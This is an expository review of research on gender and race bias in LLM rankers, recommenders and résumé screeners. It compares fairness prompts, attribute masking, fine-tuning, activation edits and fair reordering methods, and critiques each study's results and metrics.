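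The result depends on the assumption that the scores are biased. If the women's true merits were 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, the 6% loss would be real. The observed scores are identical in both cases, so they can't show which case applies.

There is some evidence that relevance labels can be biased. *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* (2022) asked 50 people to rate male and female versions of documents. For relevant documents about careers, the male version averaged 1.74 and the female version 1.62. The paper describes a tendency in line with stereotypes, but a difference this small among 50 people is weak evidence. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that researchers who study the trade-off between fairness and accuracy have paid too little attention to what accuracy means when it is measured against biased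 labels. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off false when both fairness and accuracy are computed from biased data.

The most direct test needs two sets of labels for the same people. Defrance and colleagues set one up with data on 856 school pupils, using human predictions of their results as the biased labels and their actual results as the less biased ones. A model learns from the predictions, and the researchers can then check its accuracy against the actual results. They cite theoretical work showing that fairness need not reduce accuracy when the labels are less biased. According to *How to be fair?*, controlled experiments with both kinds of labels confirm that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false. But data sets with two sets of labels are rare and often small, and the pupil task was classification, not ranking.

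However, fairness methods don't reliably repair bad labels. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn, 2023) added bias to the training data but not to the test data. As the bias increased, many standard methods lost both fairness and accuracy, and a simple model trained on the right data often beat them on both. A few methods, including one that reweights the training examples, stayed stable. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing even 20% of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative could have a sizeable effect on fairness.

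Correcting the labels directly is another option, but the corrections are hard to check on real data because nobody knows the true labels. On synthetic data, Sengamedu and Pham's corrections were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a simpler model. For hiring, researchers could have assessors rate a sample of résumés again without names or other signs of gender. If an intervention lowers quality on the original labels but not on the new ones, bias in the original labels becomes a more likely explanation for the loss.

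## Telling the model to be fair, or hiding the attribute

A company that rents a language model from a developer usually can't change the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. But it can change the prompt by adding an instruction to be fair or removing whatever reveals the sensitive attribute.

### Three fairness prompts for a recommender

Rotar and colleagues tested fairness instructions on Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They sampled 300 job seekers and 300 news readers, gave the models ten items from each person's history and asked for five job titles or headlines. Besides the roles that suggest an age, they tried replacing the neutral "this user" with "her", "him" or "them". The researchers then tried three instructions:

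- The "unbiased role" prompt describes the model as a recommender that doesn't discriminate by gender, age or other attributes.
- The "bias instruction" asks the model to consider what biases a user's characteristics might introduce, and to be fair to every group.
- The "explicit bias instruction" is similar but names the attribute to be fair about.

The paper's headline result is a fairness improvement of up to 74% from these prompts. That figure comes from LLaMA with the bias instruction, on the jobs data set with age as the attribute, where SNSV (the spread in how closely each group's list matches the neutral one) fell from 0.208 to 0.054. It is the largest improvement among 288 comparisons across three models, three prompts, two data sets, two attributes and eight versions of the fairness score.

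The table shows SNSR, the range rather than the spread, based on Jaccard similarity. Lower scores are fairer. The table leaves out the near-zero scores for news and age, which, as noted earlier, aren't a sign of fairness.

| Task and attribute | Model | No instruction | Unbiased role | Bias instruction | Explicit bias instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, age | Gemma | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
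| | LLaMA | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| | Mistral | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| Jobs, gender | Gemma | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| | LLaMA | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| | Mistral | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| News, gender | Gemma | 0.223 | 0.265 | 0.134 | 0.195 |
| | LLaMA | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| | Mistral | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.083 |

The instructions lowered SNSR for age on jobs in eight of nine cases. They raised it for gender on jobs in seven of nine, and all three nearly tripled Gemma's score. Rotar and colleagues conclude that the fairness prompts generally do better than the ordinary one, with a few exceptions, which fits the results for age but not those for gender on jobs.

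Even the gains for age are hard to interpret. A role such as "a college student" is relevant to which jobs might suit a person, so some of the difference the instruction removed may have been useful. A lower SNSR also doesn't mean the lists moved closer to the neutral one. For gender, the lists were most similar to the neutral ones with no instruction or with the unbiased role prompt, although other prompts often had lower SNSR scores.

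### The cost in quality, and too much news about women

The researchers measured quality by comparing the meaning of the recommendations with that of the jobs people had applied for or the categories of news they had read. They describe quality as comparable across prompts, which is true for Gemma and Mistral. LLaMA's quality fell with some prompts, but the paper's text and table differ on which ones. They attribute the drop in quality for job recommendations to the unbiased role prompt in the text, but the table lists it under the bias instruction. The table's column headings are probably in the wrong order, because the numbers match the text if the columns follow the order of the paper's fairness table.

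The prompt that produced the 74% gain made LLaMA's job recommendations worse, whether or not the printed headings are correct. Averaged over the four age roles, the quality score was 0.413 without an instruction. With the bias instruction, it was 0.293 (29% lower) if the headings are correct, or 0.368 (11% lower) if they are wrong.

For news, when the prompt called the reader "her" and told the model to be fair about gender, the headlines contained far more female words than male ones. Rotar and colleagues read the responses and found more stories about women's achievements and women's sport, and some lists were mainly news about women. The lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed. This overcorrection probably happened because naming the attribute drew attention to gender. The bias instruction, which doesn't name an attribute, gave the most balanced wording.

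Jaccard similarity did not reveal this problem for Gemma. With the explicit instruction, Gemma's SNSR for gender on news improved from 0.223 to 0.195 when calculated with Jaccard similarity, but worsened from 0.152 to 0.196 when calculated with similarity in meaning.

### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Earlier studies found that adding a sentence or two against bias to the prompt could almost eliminate race and gender gaps in hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still works when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write. They added names that suggest a Black or White man or woman to more than 100 real IT résumés and asked seven models whether to interview each applicant.

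Every prompt contained one of four instructions: a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, a stronger warning against favouring or disfavouring any group, a direction for the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, or a long statement on fair hiring. The realistic version also included job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page.

The table gives the gaps in interview rates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black applicants or women.

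| Model | Race, simple | Race, realistic | Gender, simple | Gender, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

With the realistic prompt, Mistral chose White applicants 0.75 times as often as Black applicants, which fails the four-fifths rule. The added company text also made some models more selective. Mistral's overall acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%, and a fixed difference in scores changes more decisions when the rate is near 50%. But if scores follow a bell curve, as assumed earlier for hiring scores, the lower acceptance rate would have widened Mistral's race gap to only about 3.5 points, so the company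 text must have affected the decisions in another way too.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted it. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of Black applicants and women.

No single instruction worked best for every model. Mistral had a smaller race gap with the strong warning than with the short reminder (4.1 points versus 14.4), but Gemini had a larger one (10.8 versus 6.3). With the short reminder, GPT-4o had almost no race gap (1.3 points) but a gender gap of 7.9 points. An employer who tested an instruction on only one model or attribute could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

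Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the race gap to between 0.2 and 3.8 points in the three commercial models tested. The gap widened again, to between 4.6 and 7.7 points, when the prompt said that only the top 10% of applicants should get interviews. In one such test, GPT-4o accepted 35% of women and 22% of men.

Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but none of its written explanations mentioned race or gender. On one résumé, it described the government experience of "Tamika Williams" as transferable but rejected "Todd Baker" partly because his experience was in government and the military. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably find it reasonable.

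Every prompt included an anti-bias instruction, so we can't tell from these results whether the gaps would have been larger without one. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the study of hiring in Japan, compared prompts with and without such an instruction. Five models scored 60 résumés from 1 to 10 under 12 pairs of names. Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.162 points higher without the instruction, and 0.137 points higher when the prompt told the model to ignore the name and not to infer gender from it. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes a reduction of about 40%. The study tested only one wording of the instruction.

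### Hiding the name

The Japanese study also used software to replace each name with a placeholder. This necessarily removed almost all of the gap, because it made the prompts for the man and the woman identical. The models still gave identical prompts different scores in 17% of cases. GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the résumés with placeholders, so the researchers left it out of this part of the analysis. An employer who rejected applicants whenever the model refused to assess their résumés could be rejecting them for a reason unrelated to their qualifications.

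Masking has to cover every direct cue. When Rozado deleted the gender label from applications but left the names, the models still favoured women.

Hiding the attribute also suits some tasks better than others. Removing names and pronouns from Wikipedia biographies would make it harder to find articles for a project on women's history. For a recommender, hiding a user's gender amounts to using the neutral prompt. Deldjoo found that even with that prompt, recommendation quality could differ between women and men because their viewing histories differ.

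### The clues that remain

Masking is older than LLM rankers. *Bias in Bios* (2019) deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from biographies, then examined which of the remaining words served as proxies for gender when a model predicted people's occupations.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much information about gender real résumés contain. From a set of 709,000 résumés submitted to eight US IT firms, they matched men with women who had similar skills, education and experience, then trained models to predict gender. In the scores below, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means the model separates men's and women's résumés perfectly.

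| Removed from the résumés | Model based on word counts | BigBird, a neural language model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | – |
| Names, email addresses and links | 0.78 | – |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | 0.75 | – |
| Also hobbies | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | – | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | – | 0.54 |

The last two scores may overstate how well masking works, because the researchers didn't retrain BigBird after removing the words. A model trained on the shortened résumés might learn to use other clues.

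Removing so many words also removes useful information. A separate screening model could still predict which applicants got callbacks until the gender score fell to about 0.7, after which its performance started to decline. Some of that decline could come from losing clues to the employers' preferences, since callbacks are not a neutral measure of merit.

**Schools and clubs.** The revealing words included "Wellesley", a women's college, and the Greek letters in fraternity and sorority names. Karvonen and Marks tested colleges directly by adding an alumni group to résumés without names. With the Meta text, four open models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over members of groups from Georgetown and Emory, by an average of 2.3 to 7.6 points. Race was probably part of the reason, because editing the models' internal signals for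 race reduced the gap, though the colleges also differ in prestige and focus.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave 18 models résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone. Its score for identifying gender (1 is perfect) was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with languages and activities, and 0.98 with all four details. By contrast, removing hobbies from Parasurama and Sedoc's real résumés made almost no difference. Tan and colleagues had deliberately chosen stereotypical details, such as building computers for men and baking for women.

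When the models scored each résumé separately, the men's versions did better than the women's in all four ethnic groups, the opposite of what most experiments with names found. A model might treat a robotics club as relevant experience, so the result may not come entirely from inferring gender. But the groups ranked similarly for male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, so relevance is less likely to explain the whole result.

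A gap in employment can suggest that an applicant is a mother. *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors* (2021) lists maternity leave among the causes of long gaps on résumés. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models tended to agree that people with employment gaps perform as well as others, but the study didn't establish whether the models would ignore a gap when ranking two applicants.

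**Writing style.** In Parasurama and Sedoc's data, "aggressively" for men and "collaboratively" for women were among the adverbs that best predicted gender. An LLM that helps someone write a résumé can add such clues. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, using 40 different names for each profile. They then deleted the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form. A simple classifier could still tell whether the name had been a man's or a woman's 82.5% of the time for résumés written by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

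The strongest clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often wrote "Fachmann", the masculine word for a specialist. The researchers had merged "Fachmann" with its feminine form but not with "Fachkraft", so the choice of word still revealed gender. Merging all three would remove this clue, but probably not all the others. Leaving the name out of the prompt that generates the résumé is a simpler solution. Clues to whether the name was German or Turkish were much weaker, and accuracy in telling them apart was close to chance for most models.

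These studies all show that a model could infer gender, but they don't show that it would use the inference against anyone. The useful test for a hiring system that hides gender from the model is to change a proxy for gender and see whether the ranking changes.

### When the qualifications themselves are unequal

Even perfect masking leaves bias in an applicant's record. Suppose a man and a woman are equally capable engineers, but her employer made her wait three years longer to lead a team, so his résumé shows six years of leadership and hers shows three. A model that ranks by leadership experience will put him first whether or not it sees their names. To correct for this, the hiring company would have to change how it measures leadership, for example by giving both applicants the same practical exercise.

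*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested masking on about 10,000 real applications. Software removed personal details, and the sample prompt told the models not to judge applicants by protected attributes. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group still ranged from 0.640 to 0.809, depending on the LLM, and the lowest for gender ranged from 0.850 to 0.997.

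We can't tell from these ratios whether the models inferred race from remaining clues or responded to real differences in qualifications. The ratios also depend on the comparison group. With GPT-4o, selection rates were 76.6% for Asian applicants, 68.5% for White applicants and 65.9% for Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants was 0.86 against Asian applicants but 0.96 against White applicants.

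Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and report that the company's own model had a lowest ratio of 0.957 for race and 0.933 for gender. It also predicted hiring outcomes more accurately than the LLMs, so the LLMs' gaps were not necessary for accuracy on this data. But the comparison favours Eightfold's model because it had learned from hiring data, while the LLMs had no training for the task.

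The researchers could calculate these ratios only because applicants had stated their race and gender separately from their résumés. An employer that hides these attributes from the model still needs them for audits, so Rozado recommends both masking them and monitoring each group's results.

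## Changing the model to reduce bias

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can change the model as well as the prompt. Researchers have trained models further on balanced data, removed the internal signal for gender or race, and weakened the gendered part of a word's meaning. Most of these trials report less bias, but some don't measure ranking quality afterwards, and one measures fairness without comparing any recommendations.

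### Fine-tuning on balanced pairs

Wang and colleagues tried to correct Mistral-7b, which had ranked men first more than twice as often as women in pairs of relevant articles. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. In a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. They chose a rank-1 correction, the smallest possible, which multiplies one column of 4,096 numbers by one row of 4,096, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers.

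Training used about 140,000 pairs for each TREC data set, with half of the answers favouring the protected group, and took about 30 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The training set contained 80% of the queries, which left only about nine queries for testing gender.

After fine-tuning, the ratios of first places moved closer to 1. But the model also gave consistent answers less often when the researchers reversed the order of the two articles. Wang and colleagues consider this a good sign, because less predictable answers can reduce systematic bias.

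A ranker that chose by coin flip would also score 1 on this measure. The table compares Mistral with three hypothetical rankers, each of which sees every pair in both orders. The comparison assumes that Mistral's answer changed with the order for every one of its missing pairs.

| Ranker | Man first both times | Woman first both times | Answer changes with order | Women/men ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
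| Mistral before fine-tuning | 24% | 10% | 66% | 0.42 |
| Judges content, ignores gender | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| Flips a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| Always picks the first article | 0% | 0% | 100% | None |

Before fine-tuning, Mistral's answers on the gender data already changed with the order more often than random answers would, so a further loss of consistency suggests that the model relied more on position. On the location data, about two-thirds of its answers were consistent before fine-tuning, so the change there could mean that its answers became more random.

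The training data may explain this. If both articles in a pair are relevant, neither answer is better, and an even split of answers teaches the model only that gender doesn't predict the answer. Inconsistency is harmless in such pairs, but it becomes a problem if the model also stops ranking relevant articles above irrelevant ones. Wang and colleagues report no measure of ranking quality, such as precision, after fine-tuning, and their test pairs never set a relevant article against an irrelevant one. The trial therefore shows a more even split between the groups, but it doesn't show that the model became fairer while still ranking articles well.

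### Training with many names

Xu and colleagues trained the model on examples built from real users' histories, with the article or job that each user then chose as the right answer. They copied each example under different first names and kept the same answer, so that the model would learn to give the same ranking whatever the name.

Copying every example under all 2,100 names would take a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues select a few names from each group. They first train a small network to predict a name's group from which of two items the language model ranked higher for that name, then use the network's predictions to select names. They describe these as the names whose group is easiest to infer, but their printed formula selects the names whose group is hardest for the network to predict. Xu and colleagues then fine-tune Llama 2 with LoRA on copies of the examples under the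 selected names.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with four other ways of reducing bias in the same model. One makes copies with labels such as "male" and "female" instead of names, and another learns a prompt that makes the model fairer. The table compares their method with the fairest of the four in each test. The gap is the average distance between each group's nDCG for the top five items and the mean.

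| Task and attribute | Fairest rival | Rival's gap | Gap with names | Rival's nDCG | nDCG with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, gender | Learned prompt | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| News, race | Learned prompt | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.527 | 0.551 |
| Jobs, gender | Copies with labels | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.644 | 0.637 |
| Jobs, race | Copies with labels | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.679 | 0.675 |

For news, the method matched or beat the fairest competing method on both fairness and quality. For jobs, it was fairer, but its nDCG was lower by about 1% or less. Xu and colleagues report that the loss is usually 1–2% compared with the competing method that ranked best. In their full results, which also cover the top three items, the loss ranges from 0.5% to 4.4%.

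For gender in news, training on copies with names left a much smaller gap (0.022) than training on copies with labels (0.050). This makes sense, since the test also used names to indicate gender. A company whose prompts contain email addresses or other clues might need to vary those in training too. The comparison also leaves out untreated Llama 2, so it shows that the method did better than the other methods but not how much of the original bias it removed.

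### Removing the attribute from internal representations

If a model's hidden states for prompts about women and men differ consistently in one direction, software can subtract that direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the hidden state, a vector (list of numbers), v is the direction, a vector of length 1, and h · v measures how far h extends along v. Suppose v points along the first coordinate, a woman's vector is (2, 5) and a man's is (−2, 5). Removing the part along v turns both into (0, 5), so the rest of the model can't distinguish them. But if the first coordinate also reflected a taste for romantic comedies, the model would lose that information too.

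Adversarial training is an older way to remove an attribute from a ranker's internal representation. A second network is trained to predict the attribute from that representation, while the ranker is trained to rank well and make the prediction fail. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper in which Rekabsaz and colleagues trained a search ranker this way. UP5, a fairness method for LLM recommenders, uses the same idea. Cui, Wang and Ning (2026) write in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* that adversarial training adds many parameters and is sensitive to its settings.

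Cui and colleagues calculate what to remove instead:

1. They take the vector that summarises a user's prompt and add a little random noise.
2. They attach 4,096 extra features, each the cosine of a random combination of the original numbers. These help a simple classifier detect patterns that don't follow a straight line.
3. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, remove the direction it relies on, and train another on what remains. They repeat this until the attribute is hard to predict.
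4. They cut the resulting projection back to the size of the original vector and apply it.

The fourth step is weaker than the paper suggests. If the classifier relies equally on one original feature and one extra feature, the full projection removes that combination. But the part of the projection that remains after cutting only halves the original feature, and a classifier can still use the halved values.

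To measure what is left, Cui and colleagues train a small neural network to guess the attribute from the treated vector. Its AUC is the probability that it gives a random member of a group a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The leakage is the average distance from 0.5:

leakage = average over groups of |AUC − 0.5|

The maximum is 0.5, or 50%. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to pick which of 100 candidate films a MovieLens user watched next.

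| Attribute removed | Leakage before | Leakage after | Right film first | Right film in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.0% | 82.7% |
| Gender | 21.9% | 0.9% | 39.7% | 64.9% |
| Age | 19.1% | 0.6% | 38.2% | 65.1% |
| Occupation | 12.4% | 1.7% | 38.6% | 65.2% |
| All three | 17.8% | 0.17% | 56.1% | 81.7% |

Removing gender alone reduced the model's correct first choices by almost a third. These prompts contain only user and film numbers, so the model must have inferred gender from viewing habits, and removing it probably also removed some information about users' tastes.

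Removing all three attributes cost much less, probably because that version also has gated adapters, which are small added networks that control how much to remove and then repair some of the damage. The first gate gives each attribute a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

h′ = h + Σ aₖ(Pₖh − h)

Pₖh is the vector after full removal of attribute k, and aₖ is that attribute's weight. The second gate controls LoRA corrections, one for each attribute, which restore information that helps the model choose films.

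This formula doesn't easily explain the near-zero leakage for all three attributes. If each attribute has a weight of one third, the gender signal typically shrinks by a third but doesn't disappear. Cui and colleagues mention as an advantage that the gate avoids completely losing any dimension. The later training may have hidden the attributes in another way, or the network that measures leakage may have missed a remaining signal.

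The new method did better than UP5 on most measures for films. On a second data set, of insurance products, UP5 put the right product first in 81–83% of cases, compared with 54–57% for the new method. Cui and colleagues' table shows UP5 ahead on this measure for every attribute, although they say it led in only one quality comparison on this data set. The two methods use different underlying models, so these results don't isolate the effect of the fairness method.

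### Moving race and gender to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks edited the activations (the numbers each layer produces) of the four open models that had developed race and gender gaps when the prompt included a company description. They first ran the models on short synthetic scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that differed only in the person's race or gender. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to find a direction for the attribute. They rescaled the direction so that naturally variable activations wouldn't dominate it.

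Their edit then moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

Here u is the direction and b is the midpoint. If the men's average along u is 6 and the women's is 2, the edit sets everyone to 4. Simple removal would set everyone to 0, which might be far from any value the model normally produces. Removal worked in early tests on Gemma-2 and Mistral, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

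The edit reduced gaps of up to 11.6 percentage points to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. It also narrowed the gaps between college alumni groups, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction. Smaller gaps are better evidence than a drop in leakage because they concern the decisions themselves. Karvonen and Marks contrast the edit with a related method in a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan. That method roughly halved racial bias but worked poorly when the prompt changed.

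| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge, so it can show broad damage to a model but not whether the model still picks good applicants. The acceptance rates are for the prompts with company details. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in these rates mainly to correcting bias.

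That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, its gaps were 10.3 points in favour of Black applicants and 2.6 in favour of women. If the two gaps are additive, raising everyone to the rate for Black women would have brought the overall acceptance rate to about 60%, but it rose to 67%. The edit must have made the model more lenient for some other reason. An employer would want to know whether the additional people it accepted were qualified.

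The study tested yes/no decisions, not rankings. Making the model more lenient overall wouldn't affect a ranking, but changing the order of applicants of the same race and gender would, and acceptance rates can't show whether that order changed. Anyone applying the edit to a ranker should therefore measure nDCG before and after.

The edit always moves activations all the way to the midpoint. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes a similar method with adjustable strength. It reports both bias and accuracy at a range of strengths, so a company can choose how much accuracy to give up.

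### Turning down the gendered senses of words

Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, used a Backpack language model, which has a part that is easier to adjust. The model stores several vectors, called senses, for every word, and these don't change with context. The surrounding text determines only how much weight each sense gets, and the model adds up the weighted senses to represent the passage.

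Afzali and colleagues looked for the senses that carry gender by comparing the vectors of paired words, such as "he" and "she", sense by sense. If the vectors for a sense point in opposite directions across many pairs, that sense separates male from female. The researchers multiplied the two most gendered senses by a number λ and left the others unchanged. At λ = 0.5, for example, those two senses count half as much. A small network then turns the result into a relevance score.

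The researchers had to train the model to rank, using about 530,000 MS MARCO queries, but it needed no further training for fairness. An operator could therefore choose a different λ for each search, for example leaving it at 1 for a search about women's health.

| Ranker | nDCG@10 | Gendered-word bias, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.241 | 0.062 |
| Backpack, λ = 1 | 0.402 | 0.064 |
| Backpack, λ = 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.053 |

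Halving the two senses lowered nDCG by only 1.7%, and the model still ranked better than a GPT-2 ranker of the same size, which scored 0.384. Bias fell by 17% on this measure and by 10% to 17% across all the measures and list lengths in the paper, so most of the measured bias remained.

The bias score compares how often male and female words appear in the results of 1,765 searches that don't mention gender. Afzali and colleagues average the signed scores, so part of the drop could come from opposite biases cancelling out. The score also doesn't measure whether equally relevant articles about women and men get the same exposure.

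The model has 170 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current LLMs, and this trial doesn't show whether the approach works at a larger scale. Most LLMs also don't store separate word senses that an operator could reduce the weight of, so a company would have to adopt the Backpack design from the start.

### When the signal shrinks but the lists diverge

Lu and colleagues give the clearest warning about internal edits. Their FairGap benchmark compares changes inside a recommender with changes in the lists it produces. They found the internal direction that separates prompts for women from prompts for men, and removed it from the five layers where the difference was largest. They applied this edit only while the model processed the prompt, not while it generated the recommendations.

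| Model and domain | Internal shift before | Internal shift after | Output shift before | Output shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 | 0.0009 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

The internal difference between the two prompts shrank by a factor of 1.7 for books and 7 to 8 for films, but the lists for women and men became less alike in all three tests. For Qwen3-32B, the output shift more than doubled, to about what reversing a list of ten films would produce.

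Lu and colleagues also list results for race and age, but those are estimates based on the three measured cases, so they add no evidence. The paper recommends rewriting the prompt as a better way to reduce the output shift. However, its figures for the three measured cases don't show that this works, because each is exactly 5% below its starting value, the same reduction the authors assume for their estimates.

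The output shift may be larger because the edit damaged the model. Removing a direction can push activations outside their normal range, as happened with Gemma-3. A damaged recommender might react strongly to any change of wording, including from "woman" to "man". Lu and colleagues don't report how well the recommendations matched users' tastes after the edit, so this remains possible.

The model may also still have had access to gender. The edit left most layers alone, and the word "woman" or "man" was still in the prompt. The model could also have represented gender in ways that removing a single direction doesn't affect. The internal measure might miss such a signal, since its fall was partly built into the edit, which deletes the direction in which the average prompts for women and men differ most.

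Removing a random direction from the same five layers would help separate these explanations. If the lists diverged just as much, the cause would be general damage to the model rather than something specific to gender. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) includes this control for prediction tasks, using BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Removing random directions barely changed the gap between groups in how often the models correctly identified positive cases, while removing directions linked to the attribute narrowed it, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy. Internal edits can therefore make outputs fairer, as they did for Karvonen and Marks, but reducing the internal signal doesn't guarantee fairer outputs.

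*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also warns that erasing a concept "is not a fairness guarantee". An attribute may be hard to separate from information the task needs, and incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection. Conversely, a leakage test can indicate a problem that users never experience, because a model can clearly encode an attribute without treating people unfairly.

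This matters most for Cui and colleagues' method, because leakage is their only measure of fairness. They could add a stated gender to each prompt, swap it and compare the recommendations. They could also report how often the model finds the right film for women and men separately. Removing gender alone lowered the overall rate from 58.0% to 39.7%. If most of that loss fell on women, the method would have made the recommender less fair to them despite leakage of only 0.9%.

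## Reordering results, and whether fair rankings give fair answers

A company can also reorder a ranking model's results without changing the model. This works with a rented model, and the same program can reorder the output of any ranker. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), however, another language model uses the list to write an answer, so a fairer order helps people only if it leads to fairer answers.

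### What one swap costs

Suppose a model gives the six applicants from the earlier example these scores: Adam 0.90, Brian 0.88, Carol 0.87, David 0.85, Emma 0.84 and Fiona 0.80. Discounted gain, which nDCG normalizes, is the sum of each applicant's score multiplied by the exposure of their place. It is 2.8662 when the applicants are ranked by score and falls to 2.8649 if Brian and Carol swap places.

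| Order | Exposure ratio, women to men | Loss of discounted gain |
|---|---|---|
| By score: man, man, woman, man, woman, woman | 0.60 | – |
| Second and third swapped | 0.71 | 0.05% |
| Alternating, starting with a man | 0.75 | 0.06% |
| Whole list reversed | 1.66 | 2.6% |

The losses are small because the scores are close. Even reversing the whole list causes a loss of only 2.6%, so a small loss doesn't prove that the new order is good. The percentage also doesn't show what happens to individuals. If the employer interviews two people, the first swap gives Brian's interview to Carol.

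Reordering causes a larger loss when the groups' scores are further apart. If every woman's score were 0.50 lower, the alternating order would lose 5.4% compared with ranking by score. The loss also grows when the target share is much higher than the group's share of strong candidates, because the program has to go further down the list to find enough people from that group.

### Minimum numbers at each depth

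A list can look balanced overall but not near the top. In a search for economists on XING, a German job platform, women were 27% of the first 40 results but only one of the first ten. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) proposed an algorithm that sets a minimum number of candidates from a protected group at every cutoff from the top of the list.

The user chooses a proportion p. At each depth k, the algorithm counts the protected candidates in the top k places. It rejects the count if k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p would give that many heads or fewer at most 10% of the time. The table shows the resulting minimums.

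| p | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 | Top 6 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

FA\*IR then builds the list from the top. If the next place must go to a protected candidate to meet the minimum, it takes the best one left. Otherwise, it takes the best remaining candidate from either group.

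With p at 0.5, the test would leave the six applicants in their original order. It would also accept all three men followed by all three women, because a fair coin gives three men in a row one time in eight. The list changes to the alternating order only when p reaches 0.7. The test is therefore a weak safeguard for short lists.

For long lists, by contrast, checking hundreds of depths at 10% each would reject many fair lists, so Zehlike and colleagues lower the threshold for each check to about 2% for a list of 100 and 1% for a list of 1,000.

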